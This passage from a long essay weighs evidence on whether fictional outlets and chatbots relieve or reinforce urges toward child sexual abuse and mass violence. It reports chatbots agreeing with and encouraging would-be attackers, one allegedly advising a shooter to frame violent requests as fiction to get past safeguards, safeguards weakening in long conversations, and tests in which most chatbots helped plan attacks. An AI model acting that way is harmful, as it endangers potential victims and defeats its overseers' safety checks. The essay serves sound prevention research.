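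Anonymity also limits what a therapist can do. The Prevent It team asked participants to report any identified child in danger, but if a participant said he was about to abuse a child and gave no details, the team could not have sent anyone to stop him. A clinic that knows a patient's name can act, but it will see fewer patients, and perhaps fewer of the most dangerous ones. Nobody has measured which arrangement protects more children.

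Defenders of outlets can best answer the evidence on treatment by pointing to these barriers. A story or a doll requires no appointment or confession, so it could reach people who would never contact a clinic. But a self-guided course also requires neither, and it does not risk strengthening the attraction.

### Why measurement has to come first

The English programme had a plausible theory, an expert panel's approval and trained staff, and it ran for about 25 years before an evaluation suggested that it might be increasing sexual reoffending. Two years after release, the sexual reoffending rate was only 0.2 percentage points higher among treated men than in the comparison group. Among men followed for seven years, the gap was 2.1 points. If the programme caused this difference, an outlet with the same effect would look harmless in a two-year trial.

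Researchers can detect some changes sooner by asking people about their urges every week. In the first Prevent It trial, people rated how strongly they wanted to view CSAM. McMahan found that a score above a chosen cut-off identified 83% of the cases in which someone viewed it the following week, but also falsely flagged 47% of the cases in which they did not. Therapists could use weekly ratings to see when someone needs more support, and researchers could use them to see within months whether a group using an outlet was getting worse. This method depends on honest answers, and it is much better established for CSAM than for contact abuse.

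Trials of outlets should also measure more than participants' opinions of them. Prevent It's participants said the course gave them hope and useful tools, but on average they cut their viewing only slightly more than people given a placebo. A fair trial would compare an outlet with both a placebo and a treatment such as Prevent It, and follow everyone long enough to detect a harm as small as the one in the English prisons.

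## What changes when the outlet is a chatbot

Almost all the evidence on outlets comes from things that can't hold a conversation, such as stories and dolls, which don't change in response to the user, and video games, which respond only within rules their designers wrote. A chatbot replies to whatever the user types, adapts to him, may remember earlier conversations and is available at any hour. It also tends to agree with him, and it can move from telling a story to giving practical advice in one conversation. Some of these features favour Substitution, but the best evidence concerns agreement, which mostly favours Reinforcement.

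### Replies, memory and constant availability

The thirty-year-old who writes stories has to invent every line himself, while a chatbot would write half the scene and change it to suit him. Defenders of outlets could argue that this makes a chatbot a better substitute, because a more absorbing fiction should more often keep someone from looking for a child online. It might also meet a need for companionship that other outlets cannot, because it can hold a conversation. The owners of child-like dolls whom Harper and Lievesley surveyed valued companionship about as highly as sex.

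Opponents could reply that the same responsiveness makes the fiction a closer rehearsal for abuse. Critics of dolls worry that an object that never shows distress will teach its owner that abuse does no harm. A chatbot playing a child could go further and say it was willing whenever the user wanted. Both arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence for either because researchers have not compared fiction that responds with fiction that does not.

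A chatbot's memory matters most for someone with a grievance. A game starts again from the same point, but a chatbot that stores past conversations can continue last week's conversation about a humiliation. In Bushman's experiment, thinking about the critic seemed to keep students angry more than hitting the bag did, so this feature probably favours Reinforcement for the seventeen-year-old.

Long conversations also weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company was writing mainly about suicidal users, but someone who role-plays a killing every night is also likely to have long conversations.

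Of a chatbot's features, constant availability most favours Substitution, because the few hours when a person is dangerous may come at three in the morning, when no therapist or friend is awake. But the chatbot may also take up hours they would have spent with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the hours of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

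### Agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. People tend to rate agreement highly, so the training pushes the model towards agreeing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports an experiment in which flattery made people less willing to repair a conflict.

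In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because its replies were too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), listed "fueling anger" and "urging impulsive actions" among the effects. There is little reason to doubt this account, since OpenAI was describing a fault in its own product, but it did not report how often users acted on such replies.

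An agreeable chatbot need not always push users towards harm, since it will probably also endorse a man's wish to keep children safe. It may therefore strengthen whichever impulse a user expresses, which fits the position that an outlet's effect depends on its user. But people in a dangerous state are the least likely to express a wish to avoid harm.

### From story to advice

Unlike a novel about a school shooting, a chatbot can answer a user's questions about his own school mid-story. This adds a danger that the debate between Substitution and Reinforcement leaves out. An outlet could leave a person's urge unchanged and still make an attack more likely, or more deadly, by making him better at carrying it out.

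Violence threat assessors have begun to see this. In April 2026 the journalist Mark Follman interviewed five of them for Mother Jones. Andrea Ringrose, who works in Vancouver, used the term "facilitated fixation" for a pattern in which vulnerable people get validation and a plan from the same source within minutes. Another described about half a dozen recent cases in which technical answers gave insecure people a feeling of power, which he called "intoxicating and reinforcing".

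These practitioners are experienced, but they see only people who have been reported. One also cautioned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence.

### The Windsor Castle break-in

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. The judge who sentenced him went through his conversations with Sarai, a chatbot Chail had created on Replika, an app that lets users design an artificial companion (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

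Chail's plan was well advanced when he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. He told a psychiatrist he had formed it early that year, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He had applied for military and police jobs partly to get near the royal family, and had bought the crossbow in November. Hilliard concluded that the idea also came before Chail's mental illness. The chatbot cannot have given Chail the idea, so the case can show only whether it strengthened or weakened an intention he already had.

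The chatbot seems to have both encouraged and discouraged Chail. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die achieving his purpose, it replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it replied that it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it replied that it would never let him die, and then agreed that they would be united in death.

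Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence commented on the effect of these replies. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. The two disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic, which makes their agreement about the chatbot more persuasive.

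Chail told the police that the chatbot was one reason he stopped. He said that while hiding he remembered it telling him that his purpose was to live, and he then walked up to the armed officer. An arrested man has a motive to say that he changed his mind, but Hilliard accepted the account. The chatbot had replied agreeably to most of the different things Chail typed from day to day, and one reply that happened to oppose his death may have helped to save the Queen's life and his own.

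The chatbot's companionship mattered as well as its agreement. Chail wrote that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, so his only confidant could not alert anyone. He also told Dr Brown that being united with Sarai after death was a fairly big motive. Hilliard found that by the day of the offence, Chail delusionally believed the app put him in touch with an angel. A doll or a story might also have fed such a belief, but neither could have replied that the love was real, as the chatbot did on 19 December.

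This is weak evidence about rehearsal, because Chail was discussing a real plan with a fictional partner, not acting out a killing in fiction. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, with a further five years on licence, and ordered him to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI has confirmed

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, and five pupils and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school.

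OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter, reported by CP24, that its automated system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account and that staff had reviewed and banned it in June 2025 for breaking the usage policy. They did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". She got around the ban with a second account, which the company found only after the police had named her. OpenAI said that under its revised rules it would now report the first account to the police.

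Van Rootselaar had also made an online game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall. This fictional outlet did not prevent the attack. It may have delayed the attack, kept the idea alive or made no difference, and the record is not enough to tell which.

It is also unclear whether a report from OpenAI would have saved anyone. Follman pointed out in Mother Jones that the conversations were far from the first warning. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. Police had once taken guns from her home and later returned them, although she did not use those guns in the attack.

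### Tumbler Ridge: what the lawsuits allege

Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have sued OpenAI. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes conversations quoted in the families' complaints. According to the complaint, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without any intent to act on them were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. The next morning she asked whether wanting to be a terrorist was a normal sexual fantasy, and ChatGPT allegedly described such fantasies as a "valid fantasy lane".

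The chatbot's alleged first reply was true of most people but wrong for her. Surveys show that violent thoughts are common, but in the survey by Fernandez and colleagues, aggression was linked to thoughts people return to, not to unwanted thoughts they find alien. A clinician would have wanted to know which kind she had, and she told the chatbot without being asked.

In another alleged exchange, Van Rootselaar raised the possibility of an attack and asked what would stop her, and ChatGPT replied that it was taking her seriously but was not calling the police. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports that a lawsuit accuses the chatbot of writing violent fiction for her. The complaint also describes her asking, six months before the attack, whether people would idolise her for a mass shooting. That would have been about August 2025, after the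 ban, so if the date is right she was using another account.

Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (The Tyee, November 2026) quotes the chatbot telling the shooter that she could "still be twisted" if she was "clever about it". An earlier magazine report had alleged that ChatGPT advised her to present violent requests as fiction to get past its safeguards, but *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that the magazine report did not describe its sources.

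If the allegation is true, some of the stories were a disguise for planning rather than an outlet. A company that allowed violent fiction as an outlet would have to distinguish people who wanted relief from people who wanted help with an attack, although both might type the same words.

### OpenAI's denials

In November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Californian federal court to throw out all 41 lawsuits. According to News Made Clear's *Court papers describe alleged ChatGPT exchanges before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), which credits the Canadian outlet The Logic, they argued that the plaintiffs had not explained how the chatbot's replies, or the decision not to alert the police, led to the deaths. They also denied having any legal duty to warn.

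The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled such recommendations. OpenAI denies the claims.

So far the public has mostly seen passages that the plaintiffs chose, and a few replies from months of conversation can misrepresent the whole. OpenAI had asked to keep the full history private, but The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on 5 December that a judge had ordered the conversations made public. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a coroner's inquest will also look at the part AI played. Either could show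 how often the chatbot discouraged her and how often it did not, which are equally important to know.

### Testing chatbots with simulated attackers

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, published a test of ten popular chatbots that it had run with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on places of worship.

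Eight of the ten chatbots gave some help with planning violent attacks in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of the attack, which it did in 76% of responses. CCDH called Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, "uniquely unsafe" because it explicitly encouraged violence.

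A chatbot that refuses a request withholds information but does nothing about the wish to hurt someone, which is what an outlet is supposed to relieve. Discouraging the user is aimed at that wish, and nine of the ten did poorly at it.

Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair. Eighteen scenarios are a small sample of what people type. The testers wrote as people who had already hinted at violence, so the percentages do not show how often ordinary users get such help. The test also had no comparison with a search engine, and some of the help may have been facts that anyone could look up. After a man used ChatGPT before an explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, OpenAI said in its defence that the information was already public, but that does not justify a chatbot's encouragement.

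The test also did not measure violent fiction, so a chatbot could score well by refusing every request for advice and still play the humiliating classmate for the seventeen-year-old every night.

Several of the companies say they have improved safety since CCDH ran the test in November and December 2025, which is plausible because they replace their models every few months. But on 14 April 2026 a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) simulated planning a mass shooting on a free ChatGPT account. The chatbot resisted at first, then gave extensive advice and encouragement during a conversation of about 20 minutes, and finally stopped cooperating. This single conversation with a persistent tester shows that the safeguards could still fail, but not how often they did. It also fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

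### Sexual role-play with child characters

There is much less evidence on sexual chatbots. In September 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation reported on a site where users could simulate sexual scenarios with chatbot characters presented as children. According to *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025), the foundation's analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated CSAM from that site between 1 June and 7 August. Nearly all the images fell into the least serious of the three categories in British law. The files' metadata showed that someone had deliberately requested illegal content.

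The argument that fiction keeps people away from CSAM assumes that the two are separate, but this site hosted both role-play and CSAM. A man who came only to talk with an invented character could have encountered illegal images there, whether made by other users or by the site's operators.

Hardy argues that such material can normalise abuse and escalate offending. The foundation's figures do not test that claim. They count images, and we cannot tell from them how many people used the site, how many only typed, or what any of them did afterwards. Seventeen reports from a single site are also weak evidence of how common such services are.

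The most relevant evidence on behaviour comes from the dark web forum survey that Samithamby and colleagues analysed. People who viewed only fictional material were as likely as those who also viewed CSAM to report flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child. Some of these conversations may have been with chatbots and others with people playing a part. If such talk usually led people to CSAM, or usually kept them away from it, the two groups should have reported it at different rates. But it could have led some people to CSAM and kept others away, with the two effects cancelling out.

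The violent cases also do not apply directly to sexual role-play. The most alarming allegation in the Tumbler Ridge case is that a chatbot discussed real attacks. The nearest sexual equivalent is a chatbot that moves from a scene with an invented child to advice about approaching a real one. CCDH tested scenarios about violent attacks, so its results do not show how chatbots respond when a user moves from an invented child to a real one.

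### Why cases cannot give a rate

The Windsor and Tumbler Ridge cases became public because someone killed or tried to kill. Nobody publishes the conversations of users who had the same fantasies and did not act on them. The cases can therefore show that a chatbot has encouraged a dangerous person and that an outlet does not always prevent an attack, but not how often either happens.

ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, according to Mother Jones. Suppose one in 10,000 of them, or 80,000 people, acted out fictional killings with it, and eight of those people went on to kill someone. Reporters and courts would see eight killers who had all used the chatbot this way, but not the other 79,992 people who had done so. The true rate of killing among these users would be one in 10,000.

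Even that rate would not show the chatbot's effect, which depends on what the same 80,000 people would have done without it. If 16 of them would have killed, the chatbot halved the number of killers. If eight would have, it made no difference, and if four would have, it doubled the number. The eight published transcripts could contain the same violent stories and agreeable replies in all three cases.

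Reading the transcripts more closely does not settle whether a chatbot caused a killing. A passage in which a chatbot praises a killer's idea is shocking because the reader knows what came next, but the same passage might appear in the conversations of thousands of people who hurt nobody. It would still be a bad reply, and a company can be at fault for it even if it did not cause a death.

The companies hold some of the missing data. OpenAI knows how many accounts it has flagged for violent scenarios and how many of those it banned. Researchers could compare people whose accounts fell just short of a ban with people whose accounts only just met the threshold for one, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. If they could match the accounts to police records under strict privacy rules, they could see whether people who lost the chatbot committed more or less violence afterwards.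 Killings are too rare for this comparison, so researchers would have to count more common outcomes, such as arrests for assault or threats. They would also have to trace people who opened second accounts, as Van Rootselaar did, because they still had the outlet.

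## Can AI help prevention without supplying fantasies?

AI could interrupt a search for CSAM, answer questions at any hour from a man worried about his dangerous urges, or help his therapist. None of these uses requires it to supply a fantasy, so their value does not depend on whether Substitution or Reinforcement is true. But they have their own risks, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

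### Ranking the roles by risk

The table ranks six roles from least to most risky, according to how much harm a mistake could do before a professional noticed it.

| Role | What could go wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training clinicians with simulated patients | A trainee learns from an unrealistic patient | Small studies of trainees |
| Warning people and directing them to help | An innocent person gets a frightening message | Randomised trials and large field studies |
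| Supporting a human clinician | The clinician trusts a wrong summary | Observational study in ordinary mental health care |
| Answering questions anonymously | A dangerous person gets reassurance | Evaluation of one scripted chatbot |
| Delivering therapy exercises | A user relies for weeks on a treatment that does not work | Randomised trials for depression and anxiety |
| Supplying simulated material | The material strengthens the urge and a child suffers | No trials in treatment |

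Training comes first because people at risk never use the system. Simulated material comes last because children could be harmed if it fails, and clinicians might not discover the failure for years. Even making realistic images can harm real children, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues argued in their paper on AI-generated CSAM. The order of the uses in between depends on their design. For example, a fixed course of exercises would probably be safer than a chatbot that answers any question in its own words.

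### The reThink chatbot

The most thorough test of a preventive chatbot took place on Pornhub's UK site. The Internet Watch Foundation built the chatbot, called reThink, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, wrote its replies. Aylo, Pornhub's owner, put it on the site. In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) analysed data from all three organisations.

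The chatbot appeared when someone in the UK searched for a term Aylo had banned. Aylo's list has tens of thousands of entries, according to *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024). Instead of results, the user saw a page warning that the term was associated with sexual images of children, with a chat window in the corner. The user could press buttons or type, and the chatbot directed them to Stop It Now, the charity's anonymous helpline and website.

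Aylo had shown the warning page without a chatbot since February 2021. The chatbot was added in March 2022, and the trial ran until the end of August 2023. The partners switched the chatbot off for four weeks in July 2023 to see the effect.

Searches for banned terms fell during the project. In July 2021, when users saw only the warning page, 1.01 of every 1,000 searches triggered it. The figure was 0.80 in July 2022, with the chatbot, and 0.88 in July 2023, when the chatbot was off. This suggests that the chatbot had a small effect beyond the warning's. But Aylo had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off. When the chatbot came back, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate before the chatbot was introduced, although there was less than a month of data. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning page, so they could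 not measure its effect.

The best-known result is that 82% of the 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one. A "session" is everything a browser's tracking cookie recorded, which could cover an hour or several months. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these people would have searched only once without the warning. Some banned terms were ambiguous, and people who meant something else had no reason to try again. Others may have continued on another device or website. About 5,600 sessions kept triggering warnings despite repeated messages.

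Searches for illegal material on Pornhub yield no results with or without a chatbot, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, so ending a search there doesn't necessarily prevent abuse. The benefit depends on what users did next, and nobody could track them on other sites.

Few people went on to seek help. The partners showed the warning and chatbot about 2.8 million times, and 1,656 users, about six for every 10,000 showings, asked for information about Stop It Now. The evaluation recorded 490 visits from the chatbot to the Stop It Now website. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably come because of the project, and they made at least 68 calls or chats. Some wanted help to change, others wanted the charity to remove the warning from their screens, and several were terrified that the police were coming.

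Requests for information fell faster than the number of chatbot sessions, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. Chatbot use peaked at 10 p.m., but the helpline closed at 9 p.m. or earlier.

reThink was not a generative chatbot. It chose from replies that the charity's clinicians had written in advance, and about 80% of users only pressed buttons. Scanlan and colleagues could read just 132 conversations, and they judged that the chatbot had handled about half of the typed ones badly. A modern language model would understand typed questions far better, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Chatbot* page raises the possibility of a generative version. But such a version could also say things no clinician had approved, so reThink's results are not evidence that it would be safe.

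### Do warnings change behaviour?

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that a warning can stop someone immediately. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates crime prevention programmes, reviews two trials by Jeremy Prichard and colleagues, some of whom also evaluated reThink. The researchers built a working fitness website and advertised it to young Australian men, who did not know they were in a study. In the first trial, the site carried a fake advertisement for legal pornography featuring adults who looked very young. This was a substitute for CSAM, which the researchers could not ethically or legally offer.

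Of 100 men who clicked on the advertisement and saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the fake pornography site, compared with 48% of 99 men who first saw a warning that viewing such material might lead to arrest. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) used a similar design with 528 people and a fake site for sharing sexual images. In that study, 60% of people who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw a text warning and 38% of those who saw a warning with text and an animation.

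The researchers assigned the messages at random, so selection cannot explain these gaps. But CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective" at reducing access to child sexual exploitation material. Neither trial offered such material, so the rating goes beyond the evidence. A man curious about legal pornography may be easier to deter than one who has viewed CSAM for years. The trials also measured one click, not what the men did the following week.

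Google has since tested warnings on people searching for CSAM itself. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examines a change Google made in February 2025 to the box it shows above such searches. The old box mostly showed users where to report illegal material. The new one, which Google designed with ten outside experts, warned of the consequences and put links to confidential help first. The study compared about 697,000 sessions in nine countries that got the new box with about 372,000 in five countries that had no box before or after the change.

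After the change, the share of sessions with another CSAM search was 3.8 percentage points lower than expected from the trend in the comparison countries. Users clicked a link to get help in 0.73% of sessions. In the UK, where the old warning box already had a help button, the share of sessions with a click for help rose from 0.5% to 1.7%. The study compares two warnings, so it cannot show how much better either is than no warning, but it does show that wording and layout matter even for people who have already searched for CSAM.

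The effect may be different on the dark web. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, tested eight persuasive messages and a neutral one on Ahmia, a dark web search engine that blocks CSAM searches. On seven days, the site randomly chose a message for each blocked search. Every persuasive message got more clicks on a link to a self-help programme than the neutral one. The most effective message was that viewing the images adds to the harm to children. It raised the odds of a click by 76%. In an earlier survey, people had expected messages about control and distress to be better at encouraging help-seeking.

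Across the whole campaign, the share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.7% to 15.7%. Some of the increase came from simplifying the page, since even the neutral message had a higher click rate than the old warning. The number of blocked searches did not measurably change, so there was no sign that fewer people were looking for CSAM. Ahmia does not track its users, so ten clicks could come from one person.

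In May 2026 the Lucy Faithfull Foundation counted 70 million warnings over two years on platforms that include OpenAI's, according to Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*. About 683,000 people, or 1% of that number, clicked through to Stop It Now. Nominet also reports that 81% of visits were "engaged", but Google Analytics counts a visit as engaged if it lasts more than ten seconds, so this figure is weak evidence that anyone got help.

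People who have seen warnings give conflicting accounts of their effect. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) surveyed more than 6,000 people searching for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* interviewed people who had offended and faced arrest. Most had never seen a warning, and those who had seen one ignored it. The interviews probably understate the effect of warnings, because anyone who stopped after seeing one was less likely to be arrested. The survey probably overstates it, because respondents were still searching for CSAM but had reason to present themselves as trying to stop.

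### Chatbots as counsellors

A warning lasts a few seconds, but a chatbot could go on to answer questions or teach someone to manage an urge. There is demand for anonymous help. Cahill, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reported desistance and help-seeking approaches of child sexual offenders on the darknet*, found that some offenders thought well of therapy but feared it would expose them to the police.

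Trials of therapy chatbots have mostly involved people with depression or anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviewed 14 studies and found consistent short-term improvements in depression but mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial, students used Woebot, a chatbot with scripted replies, for two weeks. Their depression fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than that of students who received only information, but their anxiety did not fall more than the other group's.

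The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot came in 2025. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, describes how Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half among users with depression, a much larger improvement than among people on the waiting list. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under staff supervision, which an anonymous user would not have.

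Comparing a treatment with a waiting list also cannot show which part of the treatment worked. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a generative version of Woebot with the scripted one in 160 people over two weeks. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. These are the right comparisons, but both trials were too small to detect rare harms.

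Success with depression also may not carry over to men who view CSAM. Treatment for depression aims to make people feel better, but a man who views CSAM may feel better and keep viewing it. A chatbot that mainly listens and sympathises would resemble the placebo course in the first Prevent It trial, whose users reported more unwanted effects than people on the real course. A better chatbot would help the man notice when he is at risk, leave the situation and plan his evenings differently. A trial would measure his viewing as well as his mood.

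Little of the research on AI concerns people who might harm others. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, found 20 studies of therapeutic chatbots. Most were for the general public, and the special groups it lists include survivors of sexual harassment but not people worried about committing it. IPIE (2026), an international panel of researchers, assessed more than 100 studies on tackling online child sexual exploitation and found that most interventions detect abuse after it has happened. Much of the AI in use does the same. For example, *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025) describes a Thorn tool that screens new uploads to sites such as Flickr.

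### Helping and training clinicians

AI could also assist a therapist who remains responsible for the patient. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied a tool that patients in NHS group therapy used between sessions. Those who used it attended more sessions and recovered more often than those who used standard materials. But the study was not randomized, so more motivated patients may have been more likely to use the tool, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes it.

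The tool could collect weekly ratings of urges from people at risk of offending and alert the therapist when the ratings rise. McMahan found that such ratings can give early warning of CSAM viewing but also raise many false alarms. A therapist can respond to a false alarm with a phone call, whereas an automated system might lock a patient out or report him.

Training with simulated patients could ease the shortage of therapists willing to treat people attracted to children. In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested Patient-Ψ, a language model that plays patients with different patterns of thinking, with 13 trainees and 20 experts. The trainees felt it improved their skills and confidence more than textbooks, videos or role-play with colleagues. The study did not test whether the trainees treated real patients better.

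Trainees could practise with a simulated patient who is attracted to children. They could practise staying calm when the patient discloses the attraction, or asking about access to children without sounding like a police officer. The patient would need a history and some excuses, but not sexual scenes. The main danger is that the model would make the patient too cooperative, since chatbots tend to agree.

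### People drawn to violence

Work to prevent violent extremism has mostly used advertisements and human counsellors. In 2016 Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent, tested the Redirect Method, which showed advertisements to people whose searches suggested sympathy for Islamic State. The advertisements linked to existing videos that undercut the group's recruiting claims. In eight weeks, about 320,000 people watched more than half a million minutes of the videos, but the project did not measure whether any of them changed their minds or became less violent.

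The closest evidence on chatbots comes from research on conspiracy theories, which many extremist movements spread. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to explain a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Conversations about a neutral topic did not have this effect.

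This chatbot helped by disagreeing, while the chatbots in the Windsor and Tumbler Ridge cases seem to have failed mostly by agreeing. But the participants were survey volunteers who were not planning violence. The seventeen-year-old's problem is also more a real humiliation than a false belief. The closest evidence for his case is Li and Shih's experiment, in which people's anger at work fell after a chatbot helped them see the event differently. A chatbot that declined to play his classmate could try this and suggest an adult he might talk to. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce his risk of violence.

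### Objections and replies

Critics worry that a chatbot would reassure people who should be alarmed. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr et al., 2025) compared how general-purpose chatbots and licensed therapists responded to the same mental health scenarios. The chatbots offered more reassurance and advice, while the therapists did more to get people to elaborate. A man who says he has violent thoughts may be harmless or dangerous, and a clinician asks him questions to find out which.

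Designers can reduce this problem by requiring a chatbot to ask questions, such as whether the user enjoys the thoughts or has a particular person in mind, before it offers comfort. They could also keep conversations short, since OpenAI admits that its safeguards weaken in long ones.

False reassurance could also do harm more slowly, if someone talks to a chatbot, feels he has dealt with the problem and never calls a helpline. Defenders of these chatbots reply that most such people would not have called anyone. Most participants in the first Prevent It trial had never had professional help with a sexual problem, which is consistent with that reply. Researchers could test whether chatbots keep people from seeking help by giving some people a chatbot and others only a phone number, then counting how many in each group reached a human.

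Disclosure is a harder problem. If a man types that he will be alone with his niece tonight and is afraid of what he might do, a chatbot can urge him to leave the house and call someone. But like the anonymous Prevent It course, it cannot send help to a person it can't identify. Scanlan and colleagues recommend that a future version of reThink transfer users directly to a live adviser. That would solve much of this problem, but only if a charity can afford advisers at 10 p.m., when people use the chatbot most.

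The last objection is that AI repeats its mistakes on a large scale. Google's box appeared about 20 million times a month before the redesign, so if one in 1,000 of those warnings went to someone who had done nothing wrong, that would be 20,000 mistaken warnings a month. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that people looking up a news story also see the box. They suspect that an arrest in Denmark during their study brought enough curious searchers to distort the comparison.

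Wrongly flagging people is a bigger problem when a system warns them before they do anything. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* describes an experiment on Pigg Party, an online game whose operator messaged players a model had judged at high risk of breaking the rules on grooming. Suppose a game has a million players, of whom 1,000 will try to groom a child. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would warn 900 future offenders and 9,990 innocent players. The Pigg Party researchers therefore avoided calling anyone a predator and explained why each player had received the message. Reaching the 900 justifies sending innocent players a warning they can read without much distress, but it would not justify banning them or reporting them to the police.

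Defenders reply that operators can also find and correct mistakes at scale. A seven-day randomized test on Ahmia showed which messages got the most clicks, and a clinic would need decades to see as many people. But operators can't see whether users go on to commit assaults, so a chatbot that sent more users to a helpline while making a few of them more dangerous would look like a success in the company's data.

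## What law, evidence and oversight a therapeutic use would need

A clinic that wanted to treat people with fictional sexual material about children would need a country where the material was legal, a company willing to generate it, and evidence that nobody has yet. Violent fiction is mostly legal, so the main obstacles to using it as an outlet are company rules and deciding when to call the police.

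### Fictional material in five legal systems

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court let states ban CSAM because making it abuses a child. Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-made images that only appeared to show a child, and the Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that such images whet the appetites of people attracted to children and so lead to abuse, which is a version of Reinforcement. The Court called the link "contingent and indirect" and held that a government cannot ban speech merely because it might encourage a crime later. It did not find the images harmless, and it left in place the ban on altered pictures of real, identifiable children.

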